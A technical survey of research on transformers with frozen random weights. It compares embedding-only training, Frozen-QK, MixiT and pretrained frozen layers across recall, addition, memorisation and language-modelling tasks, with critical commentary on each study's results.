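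$$\frac{n^{2/(2\alpha+d_X)}}{\sqrt{d_h}} + 1,$$

where $d_h$ is the network's width. On the sphere, this means roughly the square root of the number of examples, until a wider network spreads the burden over more coordinates. If the embedding and readout are also random, the bound becomes

$$\frac{n^{2/(2\alpha+d_X)}}{d_h} + \sqrt{d_h}.$$

In that case, extra width helps at first and then hurts, because it also strengthens the input's attention to itself. Hsu and Lai saw both patterns when they measured the longest vector in their prompts.

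Hsu and Lai drew all the frozen weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, 50 times the value Zhong and Andreas used for attention. By a rough calculation from Hsu and Lai's formulas, the smaller value might require prompt vectors up to 2,500 times as long. Layer normalisation, which their network doesn't have, would interfere with such long vectors. They leave deeper networks, several heads, feed-forward layers, residual connections and normalisation to future work.

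Hsu and Lai tested the theory by estimating a smooth function on a sphere from noisy examples. The network with the calculated prompt was almost indistinguishable from the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. They also trained prompts by gradient descent. When only the attention weights were random, the trained prompts improved slightly faster than the calculated ones as they got longer, so the construction probably isn't the most efficient. When the embedding and readout were random too, gradient descent learned nothing useful, although the calculated prompt still worked.

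Hsu and Lai attribute this failure to the size of the attention scores. In the fully random network at width 256, the input's score with itself is typically in the hundreds, by a rough calculation, compared with about 2 when the embedding is simple. When scores differ this much, softmax puts the attention on a single position, so small changes to the prompt have almost no effect and gradient descent has little to follow. As with universal transformers, a good input demonstrably exists, but training does not find it.

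The result is less directly relevant to the four algorithmic tasks than it may seem. The prompt contains the function's value at every example, and the random head only interpolates between these values. Interpolation works when similar inputs have similar outputs. In bracket matching, changing one bracket can unbalance a balanced string, so averaging the answers for similar strings would work poorly.

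### Prompting networks with specially chosen weights

Several earlier results show that a prompt can program a fixed network whose weights were designed for that purpose. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023) constructs transformers that run programs supplied in their input and written in a language with a single flexible instruction. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) describes a fixed transformer that imitates a feed-forward network whose weights are in the prompt. The prompt needs at most as many tokens as the sum of the ranks of that network's weight matrices, where a matrix's rank is the number of independent directions in its output.

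Hu, Liu and colleagues proved in *In-Context Algorithm Emulation in Fixed-Weight Transformers* (ICLR 2026) that one fixed network with two attention layers can emulate a broad class of algorithms, including linear regression and gradient descent. Their prompts encode an algorithm's parameters and create large gaps between attention scores, which force attention onto the positions the algorithm needs. *DeepThink* (2026) describes this emulation as approximate and limited to a finite library of algorithms. The designer must choose the class of functions, the accuracy and the number of steps before fixing the network.

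These networks can run more varied procedures than Hsu and Lai's, but their weights are specially designed. The proofs don't show that a random network, or one trained in the usual way, would respond to the same kind of prompt. Specially designed networks can also need impractically long prompts. Hu, Wang and colleagues constructed another such network in *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* (2025). In *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025), Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues calculated that this network would need a prompt of more than $10^{10^{640}}$ numbers to memorise two short input-output pairs.

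*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that, under mild assumptions, no prompt of any length can make a one-layer transformer memorise certain datasets. The dataset in the proof has two input sequences that share a token, and the required outputs for that token conflict in a way that a common prompt can't resolve. This doesn't contradict Hsu and Lai's result, because their input is always a single point, so no token appears in two different contexts.

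Meyer and colleagues prove that the number of input–output pairs a transformer can reliably memorise from a prompt grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. This holds for transformers of any depth, with random or trained weights. Hsu and Lai use one prompt vector per example, which is consistent with this limit. Meyer and colleagues also prove that limiting the size of the prompt vectors caps how much the network can memorise, no matter how many vectors the prompt contains. This cap doesn't apply to Hsu and Lai's prompts because their vectors get larger as the number of examples grows.

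## Which parts of a transformer need training for which tasks?

Embedding-only training freezes the attention and feed-forward layers together, so it can't show which would benefit more from training. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) froze them separately in *Attention Retrieves, MLP Memorizes* (also titled *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*). The paper compares a fully trained transformer, based on Meta's Llama design, with three variants. All three have far more trained parameters than a random transformer.

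| Network | Embeddings | Query and key weights | Value and output weights | Feed-forward layers | Attention depends on the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random transformer | trained | frozen | frozen | frozen | yes |
| Frozen-QK | trained | frozen | trained | trained | yes |
| Frozen-MLP | trained | trained | trained | frozen | yes |
| MixiT | trained | none | trained | trained | no |

In a Llama layer with the proportions used here, the query and key matrices hold an eighth of the weights and the feed-forward part holds three quarters. Frozen-QK is therefore much closer to a fully trained model than to a random transformer.

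MixiT, short for Mixing Transformer, has no queries or keys. Each head mixes the positions with a fixed matrix

$$I + W - \bar W,$$

where $I$ passes every token's own vector through, $W$ holds small random numbers, and subtracting the averages $\bar W$ makes the weights for each position add up to one. The matrix is the same for every input, so a position receives the same share of the vector at position 3 whatever token sits there.

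### Attention that ignores the input

| Task | Fully trained | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle-in-a-haystack | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| *k*-hop recall | 99.99% | 96.7% | 48.6% |
| Decimal addition | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Modular addition | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Bracket matching | 95.8% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 90.6% | 90.9% | 92.6% |

MixiT fails only on the two lookup tasks. Its 11.2% on recall is about what picking a value from the list at random would give, if the lists had up to 30 or 40 pairs. Its 48.6% on *k*-hop is higher, but a chain of up to 16 lookups that starts near the beginning of a sequence soon runs out of earlier letters. A network can learn from the position alone that no answer exists there.

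Recall is hard for MixiT because the position of the answer changes from one input to the next. A fixed matrix could do the first step of an induction head, in which each token attends to the one before it, but not the second, which has to find the match for the query wherever it is in the list. In ten-digit addition, the units digits are always in the same two places, so a fixed mixture can always combine them, and the trained feed-forward layers can then work out the sum. Because MixiT's mixtures are random, it helps to have many of them. Dong and colleagues found that accuracy on decimal addition and brackets rose with the number of heads, and their best networks for both tasks had 64.

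They argue that MixiT can't represent an induction head, because mixing with a fixed matrix is linear and recall is not. The mixing step is linear, but the network's feed-forward layers aren't, and MixiT solves modular addition, which isn't linear either. A feed-forward layer that received a mixture of the whole list could in principle compare the query with every marker and pick out the right value. That becomes harder as the list grows, which fits a second experiment in which MixiT's accuracy dropped sharply once lists could contain 20 pairs or more.

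In the same experiment, the fully trained network and Frozen-MLP solved recall at every list length, while Frozen-QK faltered when lists could have 40 pairs. So training the query and key weights helps with long lists. The smaller shortfall in the table, 97.0% against 100%, may have another cause, such as the amount of training data. Zhong and Andreas's random transformer leaves much more of the network untrained than Frozen-QK does, yet it got every answer right on lists of up to 30 pairs. It was trained on about 10 million fresh lists, whereas Dong and colleagues used 40,000.

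The high scores on the other tasks also need some caution. The paper's description of modular addition mentions no held-out questions, so the perfect scores may include memorised answers. The paper describes the bracket strings only as randomly sampled. If every string of 40 brackets had been equally likely, a network could have scored over 99% by always answering "unbalanced", so balanced and unbalanced strings were presumably mixed more evenly. Without the proportions, it is hard to say how good 96% is.

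The researchers also tuned the depth, width, number of heads and learning rate by grid search, so the table compares well-tuned versions of each design, which may differ in size. They don't report how much the results vary across random initialisations, so a difference of a point or two, such as the one involving the fully trained network's 98.6% on decimal addition, means little.

### An induction head around random weights

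In one recall example, a trained Frozen-QK network shows the usual two-step attention pattern of an induction head. As with Zhong and Andreas's random transformer, the researchers observed the attention pattern but did not test the heads by disabling them.

Training can raise an attention score by changing the query and key matrices or by changing the vectors they multiply, and Frozen-QK allows only the second. According to *Induction in Both Directions* (2026), the query in an ordinary induction head can come directly from the current token's embedding, and the first layer contributes mainly to the key. The first layer therefore has to write the marker in a form that the second layer's frozen key matrix turns into a match for the query.

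Frozen-QK trains the matrices that do this writing. Let $e_b$ be the embedding of the marker b, and let $M$ be the product of the first layer's output and value matrices. After the first layer, the position following b contains $M e_b$. If $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the second layer's frozen matrices, the final b then matches this position with the score

$$(W_Q e_b)\cdot(W_K M e_b).$$

One good choice is $M = W_K^\top W_Q$. The key becomes $W_K W_K^\top W_Q e_b$, which is the query $W_Q e_b$ multiplied by $W_K W_K^\top$. For a random $W_K$ with 256 rows and 1,024 columns, the size used in the list-length experiment, this multiplication changes a vector's direction only moderately, and the cosine between the query and the key is about 0.9. The key for another marker points roughly along that marker's own query, which is unrelated to b's. The same $M$ therefore works for every marker without training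 $W_Q$ or $W_K$.

The first step also has to work with random weights. Llama's rotary position embeddings rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so the score between two tokens can depend on the distance between them. If all the token embeddings share a common component, every token gets a similar query and key, and training can shape that component so that they match best at a distance of one. For a head of this size, the component must satisfy 512 conditions, 256 for the query and 256 for the key, and it has 1,024 adjustable coordinates.

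These calculations leave out normalisation and the effect of rotary embeddings on the second step, and training may well find a different solution. But they show how much easier the problem is than in a random transformer, where $M$ is also frozen and the token embeddings alone must produce every match.

Freezing the query and key matrices also matters less than freezing two matrices might suggest, because attention scores depend only on their product. If only the query matrix were fixed, a trained key matrix could largely compensate, and *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025) describes GPT-style models trained with the query matrix fixed at the identity. Frozen-QK fixes the key matrix too, so it cannot compensate in this way. Even in ordinary training, the query and key weights may change slowly at first. *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025) analyses networks with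 very small initial weights and finds that the value and feed-forward weights grow substantially in the first stage of training, while the query and key weights stay roughly the same size.

### How much can Frozen-QK represent?

Dong and colleagues state a universal approximation theorem for Frozen-QK, a transformer whose query and key weights are frozen at random values. A single Frozen-QK layer, made up of multi-head attention and a feed-forward part, can approximate any continuous causal function with compact support as closely as desired. A function is causal if its output at each position depends only on the inputs at that position and earlier ones. Compact support means, roughly, that only a bounded range of inputs matters.

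The proof treats each head as a random feature. The frozen weights of head $i$ determine a rule $A_i$ for turning an input $h$ into an attention pattern, and the layer's attention output is a trained combination of the results:

$$\sum_i W_i\, h\, A_i(h).$$

Because $A_i$ depends on $h$, each feature is a nonlinear function of the input. The proof then combines two earlier theorems. The first is that ordinary transformers can approximate any function of this kind. The second is that randomly drawn features can replace trained ones if there are enough of them and the way they are combined can be trained.

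The theorem doesn't limit the number of heads, so it can guarantee that one layer is enough even for recall, although small trained networks use two. Unlike Liu and colleagues' result, it doesn't give a width at which an exact copy exists, and neither result guarantees that gradient descent will find the solution. The trained networks with four or eight heads are better evidence of what Frozen-QK can do in practice.

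### Language modelling

Predicting text involves lookups and much else, and freezing the query and key weights noticeably worsens performance on it. Researchers usually measure language models by perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is on average. Dong and colleagues report its logarithm, which makes the differences look smaller.

| Dataset | Measure | Fully trained | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
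|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext | log perplexity | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| | perplexity | 16 | 22 | 42 |
| Fineweb-edu | log perplexity | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |
| | perplexity | 21 | 24 | 59 |

They describe Frozen-QK as surprisingly close to the standard transformer. Its perplexity is about 12% higher on Fineweb-edu, a collection of educational web pages. On Wikitext, which consists of Wikipedia articles, the gap is considerable, at about 34%. Frozen-QK processes 24% more examples per second during training, so a comparison at equal training time would be more favourable to it.

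MixiT's perplexity is more than two and a half times that of the fully trained model. *Deconstructing Attention* (Xue, Moosavi and Aletras, 2025) found a similar gap between models matched at about 500 million parameters. In one variant, the queries and keys came from random vectors that stayed the same for every input. Training could still shape the attention patterns, unlike in MixiT, but perplexity on Wikitext was 84.8, compared with 38.1 for standard attention. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from its wider context, accuracy fell from 22.9% to 1.3%.

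Another of their variants suggests that the missing lookups are a large part of the problem. It computes queries and keys from the raw token embeddings, so its attention does depend on the input, but a token's key can't contain any information about the previous token. This rules out the usual induction head. The variant did almost as badly, with a perplexity of 79.9 and a LAMBADA accuracy of 3.3%.

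However, a model doesn't need input-dependent attention in every layer. When Xue and colleagues used standard attention in every second layer and input-independent attention in the rest, perplexity fell to 39.3 and LAMBADA accuracy recovered to 22.0%. With standard attention only in the last layer, LAMBADA accuracy dropped to zero.

Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, replaced individual heads rather than layers. Halfway through training, they looked for heads whose attention varied little from input to input, and fixed each one at approximately its average pattern. Fixing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by 0.77% in a model with 124 million parameters and by 0.51% in one with a billion. Choosing the heads at random nearly doubled the increase in the smaller model. The result shows that attention barely depends on the input in many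 heads of a trained language model. It doesn't show that random patterns would work as well, because the fixed patterns came from training.

### Memorisation

To measure how much each kind of network can memorise, Dong and colleagues made up 262,144 random associations, each with one of 512 possible answers. Each answer carries 9 bits, since $2^9 = 512$. They multiplied the total number of bits by the network's accuracy and divided by the number of trained parameters.

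| Network | Accuracy | Trained parameters | Bits per trained parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 100% | 790,400 | 2.98 |
| Frozen-QK | 69% | 724,352 | 2.25 |
| MixiT | 67% | 724,736 | 2.18 |
| Frozen-MLP | 19% | 394,880 | 1.13 |

Frozen-MLP trains only half of its parameters, which explains only part of its disadvantage. If it had stored as much per trained parameter as the fully trained network, it would have got half the answers right instead of 19%. Likewise, Frozen-QK would have reached 92% instead of 69%. The feed-forward layers matter most, and trained attention adds more than its share of the parameters would suggest. The true gap in storage per trained parameter may be larger, because the fully trained network memorised everything it was given and might have had room for more.

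MixiT does almost as well as Frozen-QK, so input-dependent attention with random weights adds very little here. The inputs are short and have a fixed format, and the model doesn't need to search them for anything.

A model that has already learned language shows a similar division. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) describes further training of the 160-million-parameter version of Pythia, an openly available language model. With its attention frozen, the model memorised an average of 40 tokens of a passage that appeared once in every 10,000 examples, about 80% of what it memorised with all weights trainable. When the passage appeared only once in 50,000 examples, neither training the feed-forward layers alone nor training attention alone was enough. The frozen attention came from pretraining, so it was already useful.

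### When freezing attention makes no difference

A network may do equally well with frozen and trained attention because the task doesn't need trained attention, or because training failed to make good use of attention. In *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification*, Coser, Zollo and colleagues (2026) found evidence for the second explanation on five tasks from the Long Range Arena, a benchmark for classifying long sequences.

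All the attention weights were frozen at random values, including the value and output matrices, which Frozen-QK trains. "Pretrained first" in the table refers to fully trainable networks that were trained to fill in hidden parts of the same data before learning the labels.

| Task | All weights trained | Attention frozen | Pretrained first |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 50.3% | 53.5% | 72% |
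| Pathfinder | 67.2% | 50.0% | 85% |
| ListOps | 40% | 40% | 56% |
| Document retrieval | 78% | 78% | 88% |
| Text classification | 65% | 65% | 89% |

Freezing attention lowered accuracy only on Pathfinder, where the network has to judge whether a line connects two points in an image. Accuracy on that task fell to chance. The third column shows that the same architecture can do much better when it first gets a different kind of training, so the first two columns alone don't establish that random attention is good enough for the other four tasks.

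Coser and colleagues traced this improvement to attention. On CIFAR-10, networks that started with only the pretrained attention, normalisation and embedding weights reached 71.4% accuracy, nearly the full benefit. Those that started with the pretrained feed-forward, normalisation and embedding weights instead reached 49.5%. In single-layer networks, the query and key weights accounted for the gain.

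Yelp sentiment could be a similar case. MixiT beat the fully trained transformer by two points on that task, but the fully trained network may not have learned to use its attention well. This doubt doesn't apply to addition, because MixiT scored 100% and better-trained attention couldn't improve on that.

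## Where do random transformers fall short?

Random transformers do much worse on tasks that require learning a lot of information from the data, such as thousands of arbitrary pairings or the vocabulary and grammar of English, than on addition or bracket checking, which require learning only a procedure. They also fail on addition when they have many layers, and on several tasks they do worse than frozen layers from a trained model.

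### Memorising random pairs

Zhong and Andreas devised the memorisation test that Dong and colleagues later reused. Each question is a pair of numbers, each with 512 possible values, so there are 262,144 questions. Each answer takes 9 bits, for a total of 2,359,296 bits. The answers follow no rule and there is no separate test set, so the score is the share of answers that the network gets right.

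Both networks had two layers and a width of 128.

| | Fully trained | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.54% | 4.53% |
| Bits memorised (accuracy × 2,359,296) | 1,900,177 | 106,876 |
| Trained parameters | 659,584 | 262,784 |
| Bits per trained parameter | 2.88 | 0.41 |

The random transformer did better than guessing, which would score 0.2%, but it stored only a seventh as much information per trained parameter as the fully trained transformer. Having fewer trained parameters explains only part of its low accuracy. If it had matched the fully trained transformer's 2.88 bits per parameter, it would have memorised 32% of the answers. Longer training would probably not have helped, because the accuracy of both networks had levelled off.

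A likely reason is that every number appears in 512 questions but has only one vector. Adjusting that vector to correct one answer also affects the other 511. A random transformer also can't train its neurons to respond to particular pairs of numbers, as a fully trained network can. Freezing the feed-forward layers harmed memorisation most in Dong and colleagues' experiments.

About a quarter of the random transformer's trained parameters can't store anything useful, because the unembedding has a row for each of 1,024 tokens but only 512 of them are ever correct answers. Leaving out the unused rows raises the random transformer's figure to 0.54 bits per parameter and the fully trained network's to 3.20, so the gap remains large.

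Zhong and Andreas conclude that input embeddings can hold much of a model's knowledge. This experiment supports a weaker claim, because the embeddings held less than 5% of the table.

### Writing stories

Zhong and Andreas also trained language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Fully trained models reached a loss of 1.35, while a random transformer of width 512 reached 2.64. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so these correspond to perplexities of about 4 and 14.

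A fully trained model of width 32 did about as well as the random transformer of width 512, with about 0.7 million trained parameters instead of 10 million. Nearly all the smaller model's parameters are also in its embeddings and unembedding. If it has two layers, they contain only about 25,000 weights, compared with 6.3 million frozen weights in the random transformer. Training those few weights therefore improved performance about as much as making a random transformer 16 times wider.

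To show the quality of the text, Zhong and Andreas gave the models the beginning of a story about Max, a boy who builds a tall tower of blocks. The fully trained model added a little sister who wants to play with the blocks and a brother who won't share. One continuation by the random transformer starts plausibly with "Max's tower fell down and landed on his floor," but soon becomes incoherent, with sentences such as "Max are very bad and Max." It ends with a lesson about sharing, as many children's stories do.

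Zhong and Andreas describe such text as generally grammatical and on topic, though largely nonsensical. This example is less grammatical than that description suggests, and they don't report a systematic evaluation of the writing. The model uses the earlier text, since it keeps returning to Max and his tower. Nearly even attention could explain this, because an average of all the previous tokens would indicate which words the story contains but little about who did what.

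The experiments don't include a comparison between the random transformer and a zero-layer transformer. That comparison would show how much of the improvement over guessing comes from the frozen layers and how much from the 10 million trained parameters around them.

### Adding more layers

On TinyStories, random transformers with four layers had a higher loss than those with two. Extra layers normally give a model more parameters to train, but in a random transformer they add only frozen ones. The lack of improvement is therefore unsurprising, but this doesn't explain why the loss increased.

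The effect is much larger in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, where Dong and colleagues trained random transformers of different depths to add ten-digit numbers and compared them with MixiT, the network with fixed random attention.

| Layers | Random transformer | MixiT |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 23.5% | 100% |
| 16 | 22.9% | 100% |

The deeper random transformers' scores suggest that they failed almost completely. Zhong and Andreas's network without selective attention scored 26.4% on a version of this task with the digits reversed. If Dong and colleagues also graded each digit separately, their deep random transformers did no better than that network.

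Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to rank collapse, but MixiT's trained feed-forward layers also confound this comparison, since they might solve the task at any depth. A fairer test would use MixiT's attention matrix in a network with frozen feed-forward layers. Optimisation could also contribute to the failure, because the embeddings have to compensate for the scrambling in every layer and training can't correct any of it within the layers themselves.

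The results don't show where between two and eight layers the failure begins, or whether it affects every task. Liu and colleagues' four-layer random transformers still got about 90% of answers right on repeated lookups.

### Random layers compared with pretrained layers

If frozen layers from a trained model do better on a new task than frozen random layers, the earlier training must have given them something that an untrained transformer lacks.

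Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, compared pretrained and randomly initialised transformers three years before Zhong and Andreas's paper. They took GPT-2, pretrained on text, froze its attention and feed-forward layers, and applied it to mostly non-language tasks. They trained the input and output layers, the positional embeddings, and the scale and shift of each layer normalisation. They did the same with a randomly initialised GPT-2 and with one first trained on their bit memory task.

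| Task | Random | Trained on text | Trained on bit memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit memory | 75.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Bitwise XOR | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ListOps | 34.3% | 38.4% | 35.4% |
| MNIST digits | 91.7% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-10 images | 61.7% | 68.2% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, one pixel at a time | 36.1% | 38.6% | 36.7% |
| Protein folds | 9.3% | 12.7% | 7.8% |

The layers trained on text did better than the random layers on every task except XOR, where both were perfect. Some of the random network's scores are also less impressive than they look. Lu and colleagues note that a linear classifier alone gets about 92% on MNIST.

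In the bit memory task, the network sees five strings of 1,000 bits, then one of them again with about half its bits hidden, and has to restore the hidden bits. If the score includes the visible bits, copying those and guessing the rest would score about 75%. The random network scored 75.8%, which suggests that it retrieved hardly anything, although Zhong and Andreas's random transformers were perfect at recall.

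The input layer may explain this difference. In Zhong and Andreas's task, every marker and value had its own trainable vector. Lu and colleagues split the strings into blocks of 50 bits and used a single linear map to turn every block into a vector. Training can't adjust each block's vector separately, which leaves much less room to fit the input to the frozen attention weights.

These networks had 12 layers, so the perfect XOR score also shows that a frozen random network can work even when it is deep. Training the layer normalisation may have helped because, unlike training only the embeddings, it allows some adjustment inside every layer.

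*Borrowed Geometry*, a preprint by an independent researcher, repeats the comparison with a much larger model. Bektursun (2026) froze six consecutive layers from Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google language model, and compared them with six frozen random layers of the same width that used GPT-2's initialisation. A randomly initialised version of Gemma's own architecture would have been a poor baseline, because its unusual attention scaling makes untrained heads attend almost entirely to one position.

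The tasks were copying a string of bits, adding binary numbers, and predicting a cellular automaton called Rule 90, in which each new bit is 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours was 1. The table gives the share of wrong bits at length 30 for the best checkpoint of each run. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Task | Random layers (two runs) | Gemma layers (average) | Gemma runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.283 and 0.308 | 0.181 | 6 |
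| Binary addition | 0.380 and 0.379 | 0.209 | 3 |
| Rule 90 | 0.474 and 0.493 | 0.252 | 2 |

The Gemma layers made fewer errors than the random layers on all three tasks. On Rule 90, each network had an interface with 6.1 million trained parameters. The same interface stayed at chance when the layers inside it passed their input through unchanged, so it couldn't solve the task alone. The random layers were also close to chance at length 10, with errors of 0.42 and 0.46, while the Gemma layers made none.

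With so few runs, the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The two sets of layers differ in design as well as training. Small networks trained from scratch made fewer errors than the Gemma layers at length 30 on all three tasks, so the result doesn't show that frozen pretrained layers are the best choice for them.

Bektursun also tested the Gemma layers on associative recall, where they made far fewer errors than a small transformer trained from scratch (0.05 against 0.44). He doesn't report a score for the random layers on this task, which would be the most direct comparison with Zhong and Andreas's results.

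In his robotics experiments, the benefit of pretraining varied widely by task. A simulated robot using a single frozen Gemma layer succeeded at moving cubes 60% of the time, compared with about 1% for a random layer, although one of the three Gemma runs failed completely. On another manipulation task, the Gemma layer succeeded 97% of the time and the random layer 87%.

### What pretraining on simple rules adds

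The pretraining data don't have to contain any language. Lu and colleagues' network trained on bit memory did almost as well on MNIST as the one trained on text, though it gained little on CIFAR-10 and did worse than the random network on proteins.

Shinnick and colleagues studied pretraining on procedural data, which is generated by simple rules, such as sequences of nested brackets. They then trained the whole network on a new task, so their results concern what makes a good starting point for training rather than what a frozen network can do. To find out which layers mattered, they kept the pretrained weights in some parts of the network and randomly initialised the rest.

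The table gives accuracy on needle-in-a-haystack for two-layer networks of width 16. Without pretraining, these networks scored 11.3%.

| Pretraining task | Keep everything | Keep attention only | Keep feed-forward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a sequence | 18.8% | 99.0% | 7.0% |
| Remove repeated tokens | 18.9% | 88.9% | 8.3% |
| Simulate a stack | 55.2% | 98.9% | 7.1% |
| Predict nested brackets | 98.3% | 11.6% | 8.7% |

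For the first three pretraining tasks, the useful structure was in the attention layers. Keeping the rest of the pretrained network made recall worse, probably because the other parts had become too specialised for the pretraining task. For nested brackets, neither the attention nor the feed-forward layers helped alone. The benefit of keeping the whole network could come from the two working together or from the pretrained embeddings, which were kept only in that case.

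Shinnick and colleagues also tested whether pretraining had helped only by giving the weights better sizes. They randomly rearranged the attention weights within each layer of the network pretrained on stacks, which preserves the weights' sizes but destroys their pattern. The network's accuracy on recall fell from 98.9% to 17.2%. In *Procedural Pretraining*, a longer follow-up, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) also tried encouraging sharper attention directly during training. This didn't reproduce the benefit, so it matters which positions the heads attend to.

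The evidence for useful structure in the feed-forward layers is weaker on these small tasks. Shinnick and colleagues point to reversed addition, where keeping the feed-forward layers often worked better than keeping attention. But networks that kept only their feed-forward layers averaged at most 74.4%, while networks with no pretraining averaged 76.4%. The results also varied widely between runs.

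The feed-forward layers mattered more for natural language. Jiang and colleagues pretrained larger language models on a small amount of procedural data before training them on ordinary text or code. On C4, a large collection of web text, these models needed only 55% as much text to reach the usual loss. Keeping only the pretrained feed-forward layers reduced this to 42%. On a collection of Java code with no accompanying text, keeping only the pretrained attention layers worked best.

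It isn't clear why the feed-forward layers help with language, and Jiang and colleagues leave the question open. Researchers often describe these layers as the place where language models store facts, but procedural data contain no facts about the world.

### Longer inputs

Zhong and Andreas report no tests on inputs longer than the training inputs, so the perfect scores don't show whether a random transformer has a procedure that works at any length.

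Frozen pretrained layers can do worse on longer inputs too. On Rule 90, Bektursun's Gemma layers made almost no errors at length 20, which he describes as the edge of the training range, but got about a quarter of the bits wrong at length 30.

Bracket matching would be a convenient task for testing this in random transformers, because Zhong and Andreas's network could take strings of up to 79 brackets without any changes. It has 80 positions, and their longest input uses 61, including one for a question mark at the end. The positional embeddings for the other 19 are untrained, but the network also solved the task when all its positional embeddings stayed random.

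## Is the effect peculiar to transformers?

Zhong and Andreas claim that suitable embeddings give access to circuits for arithmetic and bracket matching in random transformers, "but not LSTM sequence models". Their published experiments don't test this, because they report only a fully trained LSTM and none with frozen recurrent weights. They used a textbook LSTM with an encoding layer and an unembedding, and trained it at five times the transformers' learning rate to speed up convergence. This is unclear from the introduction, where they write that random transformers outperform "similarly trained" recurrent models.

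The claim therefore depends on the inference that if an LSTM fails at a task with all its weights trained, it would presumably also fail with most of them frozen. This applies only to decimal addition, where the fully trained LSTM scored 53.0%. It scored at least 99.5% on the other three tasks, so those scores don't show how well an LSTM would do with most of its weights frozen.

The inference is weak even for decimal addition. Embedding-only training sometimes finds a solution that full training misses, as the transformers' bracket scores showed. The LSTM also seems to have failed because of its training rather than its capacity. Before writing the answer, it has to remember at most ten column sums between 0 and 18, or about 42 bits, and its memory has 1,024 coordinates in each layer.

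### Frozen LSTMs

Lu and colleagues had compared frozen random LSTMs with frozen random transformers on other tasks in 2021. In both kinds of network, they trained the input and output layers and the scale and shift of each normalisation layer. The frozen LSTM in the table has 12 layers, residual connections and positional embeddings, and about as many trainable parameters as the transformer. Some of the scores for fully trained networks come from other papers, and those networks often differ in depth.

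| Task | Transformer, frozen | Transformer, fully trained | LSTM, frozen | LSTM, fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit memory | 75.8% | 100% | 75.0% | 60.9% |
| Bitwise XOR | 100% | 100% | 50.0% | 50.1% |
| ListOps | 34.3% | 38% | 16.7% | 17.1% |
| MNIST digits | 91.7% | 99.1% | 92.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 images | 61.7% | 70.3% | 43.5% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10, one pixel at a time | 36.1% | 42% | 10.6% | 11.7% |
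| Protein folds | 9.3% | 9% | 8.6% | 12% |

On XOR, ListOps and single-pixel images, the frozen transformer scored at least twice as high as the frozen LSTM. But the fully trained LSTM also did badly on these, so freezing can't explain the LSTM's low scores. On bit memory, neither frozen network did noticeably better than copying the visible bits and guessing the rest.

On MNIST, freezing lowered the scores of both the transformer and the LSTM by about seven points. The best evidence that transformers tolerate freezing better comes from CIFAR-10, where the transformer lost about nine points and the LSTM about 30. But CIFAR-10 is an image classification task, so the result provides little evidence about access to circuits for recall or addition.

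Part of the transformer's advantage comes from components other than attention. A plain 12-layer random LSTM scored 11.7% on MNIST, barely better than guessing. Adding residual connections and positional embeddings raised this to 92.5%, but made almost no difference on ListOps and single-pixel images. How much each addition contributed is unclear, because the published scores with residual connections alone are identical to those of a plain three-layer LSTM on all four tasks tested, which may be a copying error.

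### Training only the readout

Reservoir computing, which dates from about 2001, feeds a sequence into a frozen random recurrent network and trains only a simple readout of its state. Random-feature methods do something similar with a feed-forward layer. They compute

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,\sigma(r_i\cdot x+b_i),$$

where the weights $r_i$ and biases $b_i$ are random and training sets only the coefficients $c_i$. Hsu and Lai credit work of the 1990s and 2000s with showing that a trained linear readout after frozen random layers is enough for universal approximation.

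The method works because a random nonlinear layer spreads its inputs over many dimensions, where a flat boundary is more likely to separate the classes. *No Training Required: Exploring Random Encoders for Sentence Classification* (2019) attributes this insight to Thomas Cover's 1965 work and applies it to language. It describes three random methods for computing sentence representations from pretrained word embeddings, two of which use recurrent networks. This resembles embedding-only training, except that the embeddings were not trained to fit the random weights.

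Random features have a long record in vision too. Zhong and Andreas cite a 2009 paper by Jarrett and colleagues, who found that a linear readout of a random one-layer convolutional network could compete with fully trained networks. They also cite Saxe and colleagues, who concluded in 2011 that changing the architecture improved performance more than training did.

A readout can only combine the features that the frozen layers produce, while trained embeddings also change the input to those layers. This difference matters most for generalisation. When only the unembedding was trained, Zhong and Andreas's transformers memorised many modular sums but failed on new ones. A universal approximation theorem doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees only that good coefficients exist, not that they can be found from a limited set of examples.

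### Pruning a random network

Pruning deletes some of a random network's connections and leaves the others at their initial values. In the best-known demonstration, *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2020), Ramanujan and colleagues found a subnetwork inside a random image classifier, Wide ResNet-50, that matched the accuracy of a smaller, trained classifier, ResNet-34, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. Such a subnetwork is called a strong lottery ticket because it needs no training, unlike the original lottery tickets that Frankle and Carbin described in 2018.

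Finding the subnetwork is a form of learning from data, and it involves far more choices than embedding-only training. A network the size of Zhong and Andreas's would require about 25 million keep-or-delete decisions, whereas embedding-only training adjusts 90,112 numbers for bracket matching. Pruning can also change every layer, while embedding-only training changes only the embeddings and unembedding at the two ends of the network.

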